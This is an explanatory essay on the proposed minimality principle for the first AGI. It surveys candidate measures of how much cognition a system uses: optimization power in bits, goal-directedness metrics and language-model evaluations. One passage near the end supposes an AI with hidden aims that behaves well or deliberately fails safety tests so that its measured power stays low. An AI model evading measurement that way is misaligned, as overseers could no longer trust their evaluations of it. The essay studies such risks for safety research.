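# What a minimality principle for AI cognition would measure and limit

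## The minimality principle and what a measure would have to do

The minimality principle is a proposed rule for building the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match or outdo people at most kinds of intellectual work. Under the rule, such a system should do its task with the least dangerous thinking that suffices. The principle belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers want. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) set it out in a few sentences in *Minimality principle*, on the explanatory website Arbital, and also called it the "Principle of Least Everything". Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

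He argues that the builders of the first AGI work in such a dangerous setting that making the machine slightly more powerful makes it slightly more dangerous. But building a weak AGI wouldn't be enough to keep the world safe, because he expects other AGIs to follow within about six months, and one of those could destroy the world. So he thinks the first AGI should prevent that by carrying out the least dangerous plan that would work.

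Yudkowsky ranks plans by the cognition an AGI needs to carry them out. A cautious engineer would probably rank them by their effects in the world, so a plan that uses explosives would look worse than one that doesn't. The two rankings can disagree about, for example, a hypothetical plan to persuade forty governments to sign a treaty. The plan involves no hazardous materials, but the AGI would need a detailed model of how to influence people, and that may make it worse to have built than an AGI that knows a great deal about metallurgy.

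The same rule applies inside the system. If some class of thought is dangerous but sometimes necessary, the AGI should run as few instances of it as possible. Yudkowsky's example is a search for ways to reach a goal using strategies from every subject area at once. If such searches are dangerous, designers might have most routine operations search within a single area. Searches across all areas would then be rare and visible to the programmers. The system would need explicit permission for each one, and the operators would check the results before the system proceeded.

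### Pivotal acts and task-directed AI

Preventing later AGIs from destroying the world is an example of a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately narrow because almost any project could be said to have some bearing on the fate of the world. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market doesn't qualify, because neither would stop the next laboratory from building an AGI. Using an AI to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software would qualify. Fifty researchers running at ten thousand times normal speed would do roughly eight centuries of work in a month. They would still have to solve the alignment problem, but they would no longer be in a race. The pivotal acts that matter for the minimality principle are those that use an early advanced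 AI to stop later AIs from causing catastrophe.

Some writers reject the idea that safety depends on one such act. *Pivotal act intentions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for using a safe AGI to forcibly shut down every other AGI project is flawed, and that the plan harms the institutions that adopt it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a milder objection in *AI for AI safety*: the improvements the world needs may come from many small actions by many people and systems. Even if both objections are right, anyone who wants useful but risky work from an AI still has reason to measure how much thinking the work takes.

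The principle suits a task-directed AGI, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes as a system that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. A sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit, but a genie doesn't need to be as powerful as possible, so its designers could in principle limit its power to what its tasks require. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the order to paint every car on Earth pink as its test case. A safe system paints the cars, doesn't seek more resources or intelligence than the painting requires, and asks the user before acquiring any new technology the painting requires.

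A limit on the task does not by itself limit the thinking. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy fully by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort, and then shows how a goal can look like a task without being one. A magic broomstick has orders to fill a cauldron by 1 p.m. Its utility U, the score it assigns to an outcome, is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. That seems to cap the effort, since no outcome scores above 1. But the broomstick maximizes *expected* utility, which here equals the probability that the cauldron is full, and a careful reasoner never puts that probability at exactly 1: its cameras might be faulty, or its memory. Another bucket always helps a little. So there can be an endless series of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each more laborious than the one before, with

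E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

and the broomstick prefers whichever lies furthest along the series that it can manage. The workshop floods. A rule that accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95 puts an end to the series, although flooding the workshop would still be one of the acceptable policies. Designers who want a modest amount of cognition therefore have to limit the cognition itself, on top of choosing a modest goal, and for that they need some way of telling how much of it there is.

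### Least by which ordering

Yudkowsky doesn't name a unit, but the word "least" strictly requires only an ordering, a way to say which of two plans ranks lower. The principle contains more than one ordering. The opening claim is about power, the rule for choosing a plan is about dangerous cognition, and the rule for the inside of the system counts instances of a class of thought, which presupposes that somebody has already sorted thoughts into dangerous and harmless ones. Yudkowsky connects power to danger by claiming that more of one means more of the other at the margin, but gives no argument for this there. The claim is plausible as a rough statement about one design made steadily stronger, but much shakier as a way of comparing different designs.

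The behaviorist genie, one of the genie subtypes that Arbital lists, shows why. It understands matter well enough that it might invent and deploy nanotechnology, but it models human minds very little or not at all. Another system might be mediocre at physics but superb at predicting and steering people. The genie may well be more powerful by any general measure. Whether it is also more dangerous depends on what one fears, and a designer who picked the less powerful system could end up with the manipulator.

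Yudkowsky's later account of the danger is also many-sided. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he gives several ways for a system to count as dangerously intelligent. It might be able, and permitted, to build nanotechnology. It might be able to break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Or it might be able to manipulate people as if they were machinery, given any two-way channel to them. A system needs only one of these abilities to be dangerous, so a low score on the others doesn't make it safe.

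The principle also faces a logical difficulty, because there may be no least dangerous plan for it to pick out. Suppose one plan needs deep knowledge of people and no nanotechnology, and another needs nanotechnology and no knowledge of people. If danger has several dimensions and nobody can say how much of one is worth how much of another, neither plan ranks below the other. Each is minimal in the sense that no available plan beats it on every count, but neither is the *least* dangerous. To identify a least dangerous plan, somebody has to say how to weigh the kinds of danger against each other, or show that a single quantity captures what matters in all of them. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* draws capability as a single axis, and a commenter on the Alignment Forum copy raised a version of this complaint. The commenter called the single axis "obviously an oversimplification", though a reasonable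 one for a toy model, and added that an AI's safety depends on many things besides its capability.

When Yudkowsky tries to convey an amount, he uses an example instead of a number. *AGI Ruin* offers "burn all GPUs" (the chips used to train AI systems) as a mild overestimate of the power and machine cognition a pivotal act would require. The example gives readers a sense of scale, but an engineer couldn't use it to tell which of two systems is closer to being able to carry out such an act.

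### Four tests for a measure

A quantity that could stand behind the word "least" would have to meet four conditions.

1. Someone can define it without already knowing which thoughts are dangerous.
2. Someone can read it off a real system before anyone uses that system for the task.
3. Danger rises and falls with it.
4. Some level of it suffices for the task while danger is still low.

The condition on definition rules out circular measures such as "amount of dangerous thought", which an engineer could count only with the list of dangers that the measure was supposed to provide. Yudkowsky's search across subject areas avoids this problem because an engineer can count, at least roughly, the areas a search draws on without holding any view about harm. That broad searches are the dangerous ones is a separate claim, which could be false, and Yudkowsky introduces it with an "if".

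The measurement has to be available before the system acts. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that builders can learn a good deal from weaker systems, but that an error with a sufficiently powerful one, on what he calls the first critical try, may leave nobody to learn from it. A quantity that engineers can compute only from the results of the action therefore comes too late. The measurement also has to stay accurate while the system is running. Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out that greater cognitive ability is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system has a reason to acquire more of it, and designers would have to remove that reason everywhere it arises. Otherwise the system may change after it is measured, and the measurement may no longer describe it.

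The minimality principle needs a quantity that danger rises and falls with, so that designers can make a system safer by reducing it. This requires more than a correlation. A thermometer reading rises when a room gets hotter, but putting the bulb in ice doesn't cool the room. Likewise, a score might climb steadily across a series of increasingly dangerous systems and still be useless as a limit, because a designer could lower the score without reducing the danger.

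The last condition compares two values of the quantity. The sufficiency threshold is the lowest value at which the task gets done, and the danger threshold is the value at which catastrophe becomes a serious possibility. If the sufficiency threshold is lower than the danger threshold, a system limited to a value between them can do the task at low risk. If it is higher, every system strong enough for the task is also strong enough to cause a catastrophe. Builders following the principle would still keep the quantity as low as the task allows, but the system would no longer be too weak to cause a catastrophe, and safety would have to come from what it is trying to do.

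Systems far to the left are easy to find. Arbital mentions Google Maps, and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, as artefacts that are perfectly safe but can't perform a pivotal act. A more serious example is an AI so tightly confined that it can only output proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. Such an AI might well be safe, but nobody has found a way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable. A limited AI needs a pivotal act that doesn't require most dangerous abilities. Arbital treats the search for one as the central question of the approach, and the search is hard because most interesting tasks require general cognitive abilities.

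Writers disagree about whether any gap exists, and Yudkowsky himself later denied that one exists for pivotal acts. Carlsmith, writing in 2025, is more hopeful. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He doesn't claim that such a period is certain to come or that it would last long. In his version, neither threshold is a fixed property of the machine. Better precautions, such as stronger computer security, raise the danger threshold. The sufficiency threshold depends on the task, since helping rival parties to coordinate may take less capability than doing alignment research. A figure for "the least that suffices" therefore means little without a stated task and setting.

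### The candidates

Several quantities could plausibly fill the blank. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces a list of design principles for a limited AI from a work of online fiction that Yudkowsky co-writes. The list includes versions of three of these quantities: mild optimization, short-sightedness and the separation of subject areas.

Optimization power is how unlikely it would be, without an optimizer, to get an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, by the optimizer's own ranking. It is measured in bits, which makes it the candidate that most resembles a physical unit. The amount of search is how many options a system examines before it acts, and search breadth is how many kinds of strategy, from how many subject areas, it considers for one goal. Strength of optimization is how far a system pushes towards the extreme of its score. A system that optimizes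 mildly, if asked to paint one car pink, would paint it and then stop. Domain knowledge is what a system knows about each subject, so a limit on it might leave a system expert in chemistry but ignorant of psychology. The planning horizon is how far into the future a system considers the consequences of its choices. Capability evaluations test what a system can do, often with a threshold score that triggers safeguards. Engineers can run them on a real system before it goes into use, even if nobody knows what kind of thinking produced the score.

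## Optimization power measured in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a unit for optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), nine years before he published the minimality principle. An observer who thinks a system is powerful and knows roughly what it prefers will expect the world to end up in a state that the system ranks highly. Yudkowsky turned that expectation into a number by measuring how small a target the system has hit.

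The calculation needs a preference ordering, which says which of any two outcomes the system ranks higher, and a way of measuring the space of possible outcomes. If there are finitely many outcomes, counting them will do. One counts the outcomes that the system ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, divides by the total, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

OP(x) = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as x ÷ all outcomes)

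Outcomes usually aren't equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Oldenziel, 2023) replaces the share of outcomes with a probability. It defines the optimization power of x as −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x), where P is the baseline distribution, the probabilities of outcomes when nothing is optimizing.

Suppose there are eight equally likely states, X₀ to X₇, and the system prefers higher numbers. If it brings about X₆, two of the eight states (X₆ and X₇) are at least as good. That share is 1/4, so the system has exerted 2 bits. Reaching X₇ gives a share of 1/8 and 3 bits, while X₄ gives a share of 1/2 and 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the share. In an earlier essay, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky notes that 20 bits is enough to hit a one-in-a-million target. Everyday objects require far more bits than that. A Toyota Corolla contains something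 like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no arrangement of them is a vehicle of any kind.

Bits add up over independent problems because independent probabilities multiply. A system that reaches X₆ on one eight-state problem and X₇ on another has hit a target covering 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32 of the combined space, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits. This holds if one counts only the pairs of results that are at least as good on both problems. If the system instead ranks pairs by their total score, (X₇, X₆) is just as good as (X₆, X₇), so three of the 64 pairs qualify and the total is about 4.4 bits.

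The measure has some appeal as a candidate for the minimality principle because its formula has no term for harm and a limit of 40 bits would at least be definite. But it is difficult to find out how many bits a particular system has exerted.

### What moves the figure besides ability

Suppose a machine has to print a whole number, prefers small ones, and prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible outputs and the machine has exerted about 33 bits of optimization power. If the printer has room for twenty digits, the same 0 counts as about 66 bits, although the problem is no harder and the machine simply had more bad answers available. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore objected that the figure seems to depend on the size of the problem space more than on anything else.

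The figure also depends on a system's position in the world. A foolish king gets more of what he wants than a brilliant peasant does, so he has more optimization power. The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky at the time how optimization power differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. This fairly defends his account of intelligence, but it doesn't help someone who wants to limit an AI. A system with no network connection might score close to zero in the laboratory and very high a week later, after someone has given it a bank account and a staff, even though it thinks the same way.

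The measure can also credit an agent for other people's work. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world by your ranking and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the measure assigns vastly more optimization power to whoever presses the first. By the same reasoning, pressing a button that somebody else built can score as high as building it. An AI that downloads a finished reactor design hits the same target as one that works out the design from basic physics, but anyone trying to minimize the AI's thinking would much prefer the one that downloads it.

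Yudkowsky was aware of this and spoke of "optimization processes" rather than "optimizers", since producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. The measure can describe the whole process well enough. But the minimality principle is a rule for one machine, and the formula can't divide the bits between that machine and everything it relied on.

The hardest problem is the baseline distribution. Calling eight states equally likely means they would be equally likely if the system weren't there. But these are states of the whole world, which includes the system. A world where X₆ came about by luck differs from one where an AI brought it about, since only the second contains the AI. To call both worlds X₆, somebody has to decide which differences to ignore.

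The number of bits can also depend greatly on the baseline. As an invented example, suppose an AI finds a drug for some disease. If one random molecule in 2⁶⁰ would have worked as well, the AI has exerted 60 bits of optimization power relative to random chemistry. If human chemists would have had a one-in-four chance of finding an equally good drug without it, the AI has exerted 2 bits relative to what would have happened anyway. Yudkowsky noticed that people switch between such baselines. They tend to give no credit for a solution that looks obvious to them, even one a chimpanzee could never find, and he thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress.

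The commenter with the two buttons thought that finding the baseline was essentially the whole problem. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, so a sensible baseline should make getting one more probable in Berkeley. But constructing that baseline requires already knowing what makes some things harder to achieve than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to help determine. Another commenter objected that someone who understood a system completely would never be surprised by its results, so nothing would count as an optimizer. The reply was that the relevant surprise is how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present. This answers the objection, but the figure still depends on the beliefs of whoever calculates it, so two careful engineers could get different numbers for the same machine.

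### Power and effort

These defects all arise because the formula measures what a system achieves, while the minimality principle concerns the thinking that goes into achieving it. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared a system that climbs a single hill with a system that finds the highest peak in a landscape of many hills. If both landscapes are the same size and contain equally few points that high, both systems have exerted the same number of bits, although finding the highest of many peaks seems to take more ability. Yudkowsky replied that the reader was asking about effort, which depends on the search method, whereas he was measuring only the size of the target. A much later comment in the same thread states the distinction most clearly. Power can be observed from outside, regardless of how a mind works, while effort is roughly the number of steps a search takes multiplied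 by the resources each step uses.

Achieving the same number of bits can take vastly different amounts of search. A lock with twenty on-off switches has 2²⁰ settings, a little over a million, and one of them opens it. Without feedback, trying settings one after another takes about half a million attempts on average. If each switch clicks when it is in the right position, twenty attempts are enough. Opening the lock takes 20 bits of optimization either way. Blind guessing is about the least efficient way to gain bits, since drawing n candidates at random and keeping the best one gains only about log₂ n bits.

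In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. On this view, evolution is powerful but stupid, because it needed millions of species and billions of years, while human engineers need far fewer resources. One commenter pointed out that if resources aren't counted, trying every possibility is usually the best algorithm.

Limiting a system's effort without limiting its power would not obviously make it safer. If designers set a tight limit on effort but keep looking until they find a system that can do a hard task, they will favor systems that get a lot of power out of few resources, and by Yudkowsky's definition those are the most intelligent ones. Effort also depends on what the system already knows. Yudkowsky suggested that playing checkers might require no optimization power now that a program can play it provably correctly,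 though several readers disagreed. If he is right, a system could do something formidable with almost no effort because the search took place earlier, during its training or in somebody else's laboratory.

The formula also can't measure a system's power before the system acts, because it takes the achieved outcome as its input. Yudkowsky describes a variant that could be used earlier, which ranks possible plans by their expected utility and measures what share of them are at least as good as the plan the system has chosen. But the evaluator then has to supply the probabilities. A system smarter than the evaluator may have better ones, and *Optimization* concludes that the evaluator will then underestimate its power. A plan that looks mediocre to the evaluator might be extremely effective for reasons the evaluator can't see. So the estimate is likely to be too low for the systems that most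 need a limit. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody can calculate the quantity exactly outside small formal domains, and he offers it as an ideal that practical methods approximate.

### Six requirements that lead back to expected utility

If some of these problems come from the particular formula, a better one might remove them. MacDermott and Oldenziel looked for one. Claude Shannon had turned the vague notion of information into a quantity with one unit and clear mathematical properties, and they hoped the same could be done for optimization.

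Yudkowsky's formula depends only on the order of the outcomes, not on how far apart their utilities are. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A safe action always leads to the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. A gamble leads to the worst or the best outcome with equal probability, so its expected utility is 2. The safe action scores about 0.58 bits. The gamble scores 0 bits half the time and about 1.58 bits the other half, for an average of about 0.79. The gamble therefore counts as stronger optimization on average, although the system would prefer the safe action.

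Utilities are hard to include because a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Multiplying all the utilities by ten, or adding a hundred to each, leaves the preferences unchanged. MacDermott and Oldenziel found that several proposals fail for this reason. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had shown how to translate utilities into bits, but multiplying the utilities by ten also multiplies his bits by ten. Alex Altair had proposed dividing the gain in expected utility by the expected utility, but that ratio changes when a constant is added to the utilities. MacDermott and Oldenziel tried measuring utilities from the worst outcome, but this makes the score depend on what that outcome is, even if it has no chance of happening. In the eight-state example, with utilities from 0 to 7, X₆ scores about 1.1 bits on their formula, and adding a catastrophe with probability zero pushes the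 score towards 2.

Their follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), states what a good measure of optimization should do. Let p be the baseline distribution over outcomes, pₐ the distribution that results from action a, and u the utility function.

1. Continuity: a tiny change in p, pₐ or u changes the figure only slightly.
2. Scaling: multiplying u by a positive number changes nothing.
3. Translation: adding a constant to u changes nothing.
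4. Zero: an action that leaves expected utility where it was scores 0.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with a higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: choosing between two actions by the toss of a coin scores the average of the two.

A seventh requirement is informal. The measure should be "interesting and not weird", which means mainly that it should tell us something that expected utility doesn't. Proposition 1 shows how little room the other six leave for that. A measure satisfies all of them only if it has the form

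OP(p, pₐ, u) = the expected value of v under pₐ,

where v is the same utility function as u, rescaled and shifted so that its expected value under the baseline is 0. The proof is short. Convex-linearity means that the figure must be an average of scores for single outcomes. Strict monotonicity means that those scores must rank every gamble in the same order as u does, and by a classic theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and their zero point. The requirement about zero then fixes the zero point.

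The simplest measure of this form divides the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two reference outcomes. The baseline has an expected utility of 3.5, so with the best and worst of the eight states as references, X₆ scores (6 − 3.5) ÷ 7, or about 0.36, and X₇ scores 0.5. These scores are reasonable, but they are just expected utility on a different scale. The proposition doesn't prove that every such measure is uninteresting, since the unit of v may depend on p and u in some cleverer way, but MacDermott and Oldenziel call it moderately strong evidence.

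The result is also discouraging for the minimality principle. A figure of this sort measures how much better off a system is by its own preferences, in a unit that comes from those same preferences. It therefore gives an engineer no common scale for comparing a paper-folding robot with a system that designs viruses.

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested giving up convex-linearity. He starts from a notion of disturbance, a measure of how much an action changes the world that takes no account of anyone's goals. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance that would have been enough to get a result at least as good:

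OP⁺(p, pₐ, u) = min D(p ‖ p′), over all p′ with an expected utility at least as high as that of pₐ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the default chance of success is 50%, an action that raises it to 75% scores about 0.2 bits, and one that raises it to 99% scores about 2.3. Making success certain scores infinitely many bits, because this divergence is infinite whenever an outcome that is possible under p has zero probability under p′. Reversing the divergence would avoid that and give the familiar 3 bits for the best of eight states. Garrabrant's measure, with a matching term for actions that make things worse, meets the other five formal requirements.

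His idea also comes closest to the word "least" in the minimality principle, since it concerns how small an intervention would have sufficed. But it doesn't penalize the system's actual intervention for being larger. An action that reaches the goal while changing little else gets the same score as one that reaches an equally good result while changing much of the world. The extra change counts as wasted motion, though for safety it may be the part worth measuring.

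A comment on *Optimisation Measures* challenges the strict monotonicity requirement with an example. Someone who wants to maximize their income can take a menial job or rob a stranger at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays better, strict monotonicity implies that taking it is the greater feat of optimization, which the commenter found absurd. The reply conceded that measuring difficulty instead was reasonable, but defended giving credit only for useful optimization, because skill at robbery isn't very impressive if it gains you nothing. That defense makes sense for a theory of rational choice, but a safety engineer would want to know that the system is capable of robbery even when it gains nothing from it.

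### Goal-directedness

All of these formulas require the system's preferences as an input, but nobody has written down the preferences of a trained neural network. Yudkowsky suggested using part of the evidence to infer a system's preferences and the rest to work out how powerful it is. Several later measures include that inference. They measure how far a system behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, and they are the closest thing to optimization power that anyone has computed for real programs.

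MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To find out how well the goal "get the cheese" predicts this, they build a family of model mice that are as random as possible for a given level of success. The probability that a model mouse chooses an action d is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of d), so β = 0 gives random wandering and a very large β gives a mouse that never misses. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the accuracy of the best model in the family minus the accuracy of guessing at random:

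MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (log π_β(d) − log (1/n)) ]

The sum runs over the mouse's decisions, π_β(d) is the model's probability for the action taken, and n is the number of actions available. For the 80% mouse, the best model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, and the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese has an MEG of 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms, so they are in nats, and 0.69 nats is 1 bit.

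The measure solves the problem of units, since rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score. A system that can't influence the cheese scores 0. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure ignores direction and the cheese predicts the mouse's behavior perfectly.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach the far corner while a wind pushes it towards a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its MEG fell towards 0. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. MEG with respect to the stated goal went down, because success was now weaker evidence of deliberate steering. MEG stayed high when the algorithm searched for the goal that best explained the behavior, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those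 were its goal.

The CliffWorld result shows that MEG depends heavily on which goals the investigator considers. Any agent with fixed habits is perfectly goal-directed towards performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in computing a language model's MEG with respect to the text it writes. Conversely, a system strongly directed towards something nobody thought to include may get a reassuringly low score. They also warn that the computation may be intractable for large problems, and that two almost identical agents can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different parts of the environment. They advise reading MEG as a measure of evidence, so a low value shows only that the chosen variables contain little sign of a goal.

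Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has a definition of goal-directed intelligence that stays closer to the original bits. She counts policies, meaning complete rules for behaving, where Yudkowsky counts outcomes. Her baseline is the universal prior, which draws computer programs at random and favors short ones. Leaving aside limits on computing time, and for fixed beliefs about the environment, a system's score is roughly

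−log₂ P(a randomly drawn program does at least as well by U) − K(U),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the utility function U. The subtraction deals with the problem of invented goals. For any behavior whatever, someone can make up a utility function that rates that behavior highest, but the function will take about as many bits to write down as it earns. Kosoy's choice of baseline is also less arbitrary than most, but nobody can compute the universal prior exactly.

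Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe their definition as similar to a simplified version of Kosoy's. They compare two procedures for generating a policy. For example, one procedure might pick a policy at random, while the other picks a reward function at random and then solves for a policy that does well by it. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probabilities under the two procedures, and they train a classifier to estimate it. In small artificial environments, the classifier relied mostly on whether a policy stayed in one state, which goal-seeking policies did less often. They also tested the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They fine-tuned some copies with feedback on a single random word fragment in each text and others with feedback on every fragment. A classifier could distinguish the two groups using their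 internal activity, even on a second dataset. It detected a difference in training, which is linked to goal-directedness only by analogy, and Xu and Rivera present the evidence as preliminary.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective quantity to measure. They ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants that piece or any piece, wants to eat it now or merely to own it, or just wants to stop being hungry. Each answer specifies a different goal, and the observed behavior may fit all of them. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it walks, and think that whether the mouse is goal-directed towards the black hole depends on how one sets up the model. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects of the other, and the calculation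 quickly becomes intractable. They conclude that a score of this kind only shows how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this when they call MEG a measure of evidence. The objection seems most serious when a limit is set on a single figure, because a developer could lower the figure by redescribing the goal.

### Measurements on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something that optimization power leaves out, namely how much of its ability a model uses. They define goal-directedness as

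GD = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

A weak model that fully uses its abilities can therefore score 1, higher than a very capable model that doesn't. The denominator is estimated by breaking tasks into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it can measure each block any number of times with a noisy ruler. A separate test records how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block when that is its only task. A simulation then calculates how tall the towers would be if the model measured that carefully every time.

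None of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to use its abilities fully on this task. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then went ahead without taking more. The models ranked roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the quantity is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its performance, though it still fell well short of what it could do, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered its performance. The tests used a toy world, with at most five blocks in most tasks, and models from early 2025 and earlier. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these kept inventing the environment's replies and were hard to evaluate.

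Low goal-directedness (GD) would be an odd target for the minimality principle, because it would mean that the system has abilities it isn't using, and a change of prompt might be enough to make it use more of them. Still, the work of Everitt and colleagues gives some evidence that effort and ability can vary separately in a real system. They also point out that a system has to be strongly goal-directed before it will resort to unethical means for a distant end.

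More recent work looks inside the models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes to a goal square. Its moves were less accurate in larger and more crowded mazes, but rotating or mirroring the maze did not affect accuracy. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A measure based only on the goal square would have counted these moves as errors and missed the agent's attraction to the key.

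Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity and could recover a rough map of the maze and the next few planned moves. They argue that behavior alone can't show how goal-directed a system is. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability, and an agent with hidden aims may behave well, or fail a safety test, because that serves those aims. Hidden aims are a problem for every measure based on results, including Yudkowsky's, since a system could keep its bits low while it is being measured. Examining a model's internal activity may eventually help with that, but so far researchers have used it to find plans, not to quantify them. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), for example, looks for traces of sub-goals inside models that write code, and finds components whose combined output carries information about what the model is about to do.

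### Bits and danger

Even a perfect measurement of optimization power would not show whether fewer bits mean less danger. Suppose one molecule in a million cures a disease and one in a million is a deadly poison. Finding either takes about 20 bits of optimization. The formula takes the system's ranking of outcomes as an input and treats every ranking alike, so it gives the same score to a system that finds the cure and one that finds the poison.

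A plan can also cause harm that adds no bits to its measured optimization power. Yudkowsky explains optimization as moving disorder out of the things one cares about and into things one doesn't. For example, an operation that sets an important switch gives off a little waste heat, which doesn't affect the score because the ranking of outcomes leaves it out. Similarly, if a system ranked outcomes only by how much steel a factory produced, two plans that yielded equal amounts of steel would have equal optimization power, even if one of them poisoned a river. In most accounts of how a powerful AI could do damage, the harm to people is also a side effect that the AI's ranking leaves out.

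A limit would also need to specify a period of time. Bits add up, so a system restricted to 2 bits per decision can exert 100 bits over fifty independent decisions. A limit on its lifetime total would prevent this, but it would also stop the system from doing long stretches of harmless routine work.

Extremely low values of the measure do seem safe. Yudkowsky writes in *Optimization* that an AI with only a very weak ability to steer the future can't do much harm or much good. Any cap must therefore be high enough to allow a hard task if the AI is meant to do one. If stopping other AI projects takes 60 bits, the sufficiency threshold is 60.

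The danger threshold depends on how many bits a catastrophe takes, which in turn depends on the baseline. *Optimization* opens with a remark by the biologist Richard Dawkins that there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive. If the baseline is a random arrangement of atoms, nearly every outcome is lifeless, so a system aiming for a dead planet would need almost no optimization power, far less than any useful task requires. Extinction within the year is very improbable if the baseline is the world carrying on as usual, so it would take many bits, perhaps more than the task. The same cap could therefore be far too loose or reasonably safe, depending on a baseline that nobody knows how to choose. Designers can avoid this problem where they can set the baseline, as they do with a quantilizer, but the system's safety then depends on how harmless that baseline is.

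## The amount and breadth of search

Unlike optimization power, which depends on what a system achieves, the amount of search depends on how many options the system examines. Counting options doesn't require judging what would have happened without the system, so engineers might be able to measure search directly from the machine.

The simplest case is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. Engineers choose n, so in this case at least they know the exact amount of search. They can also use the model's ordinary answers as the baseline distribution instead of having to imagine a world without optimization.

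Even so, the usual measures disagree about how much optimization n draws amount to. For n = 1,000 and continuous scores, so that no two answers tie, the figures are:

| Measure | Formula | Value for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the number of draws | log₂ n | 10.0 bits |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline | (ln n − (n − 1)/n) ÷ ln 2 | 8.5 bits |
| Expected optimization power | (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ÷ ln 2 | 10.8 bits |

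*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the best of n answers has a τⁿ chance of beating no more than a share τ of the model's ordinary answers. This explains the differences. The best of 1,000 lies, on average, in the top 1/1,001 of ordinary answers, which is very nearly what log₂ n assumes. Expected optimization power averages the bits instead of the shares. A rare batch whose best answer is one in a million counts as 20 bits, and such batches pull the average up to 10.8. The divergence is lower because there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 answers falls in the top thousandth, so the winners are more spread out and closer to the baseline than draws from the top thousandth would be.

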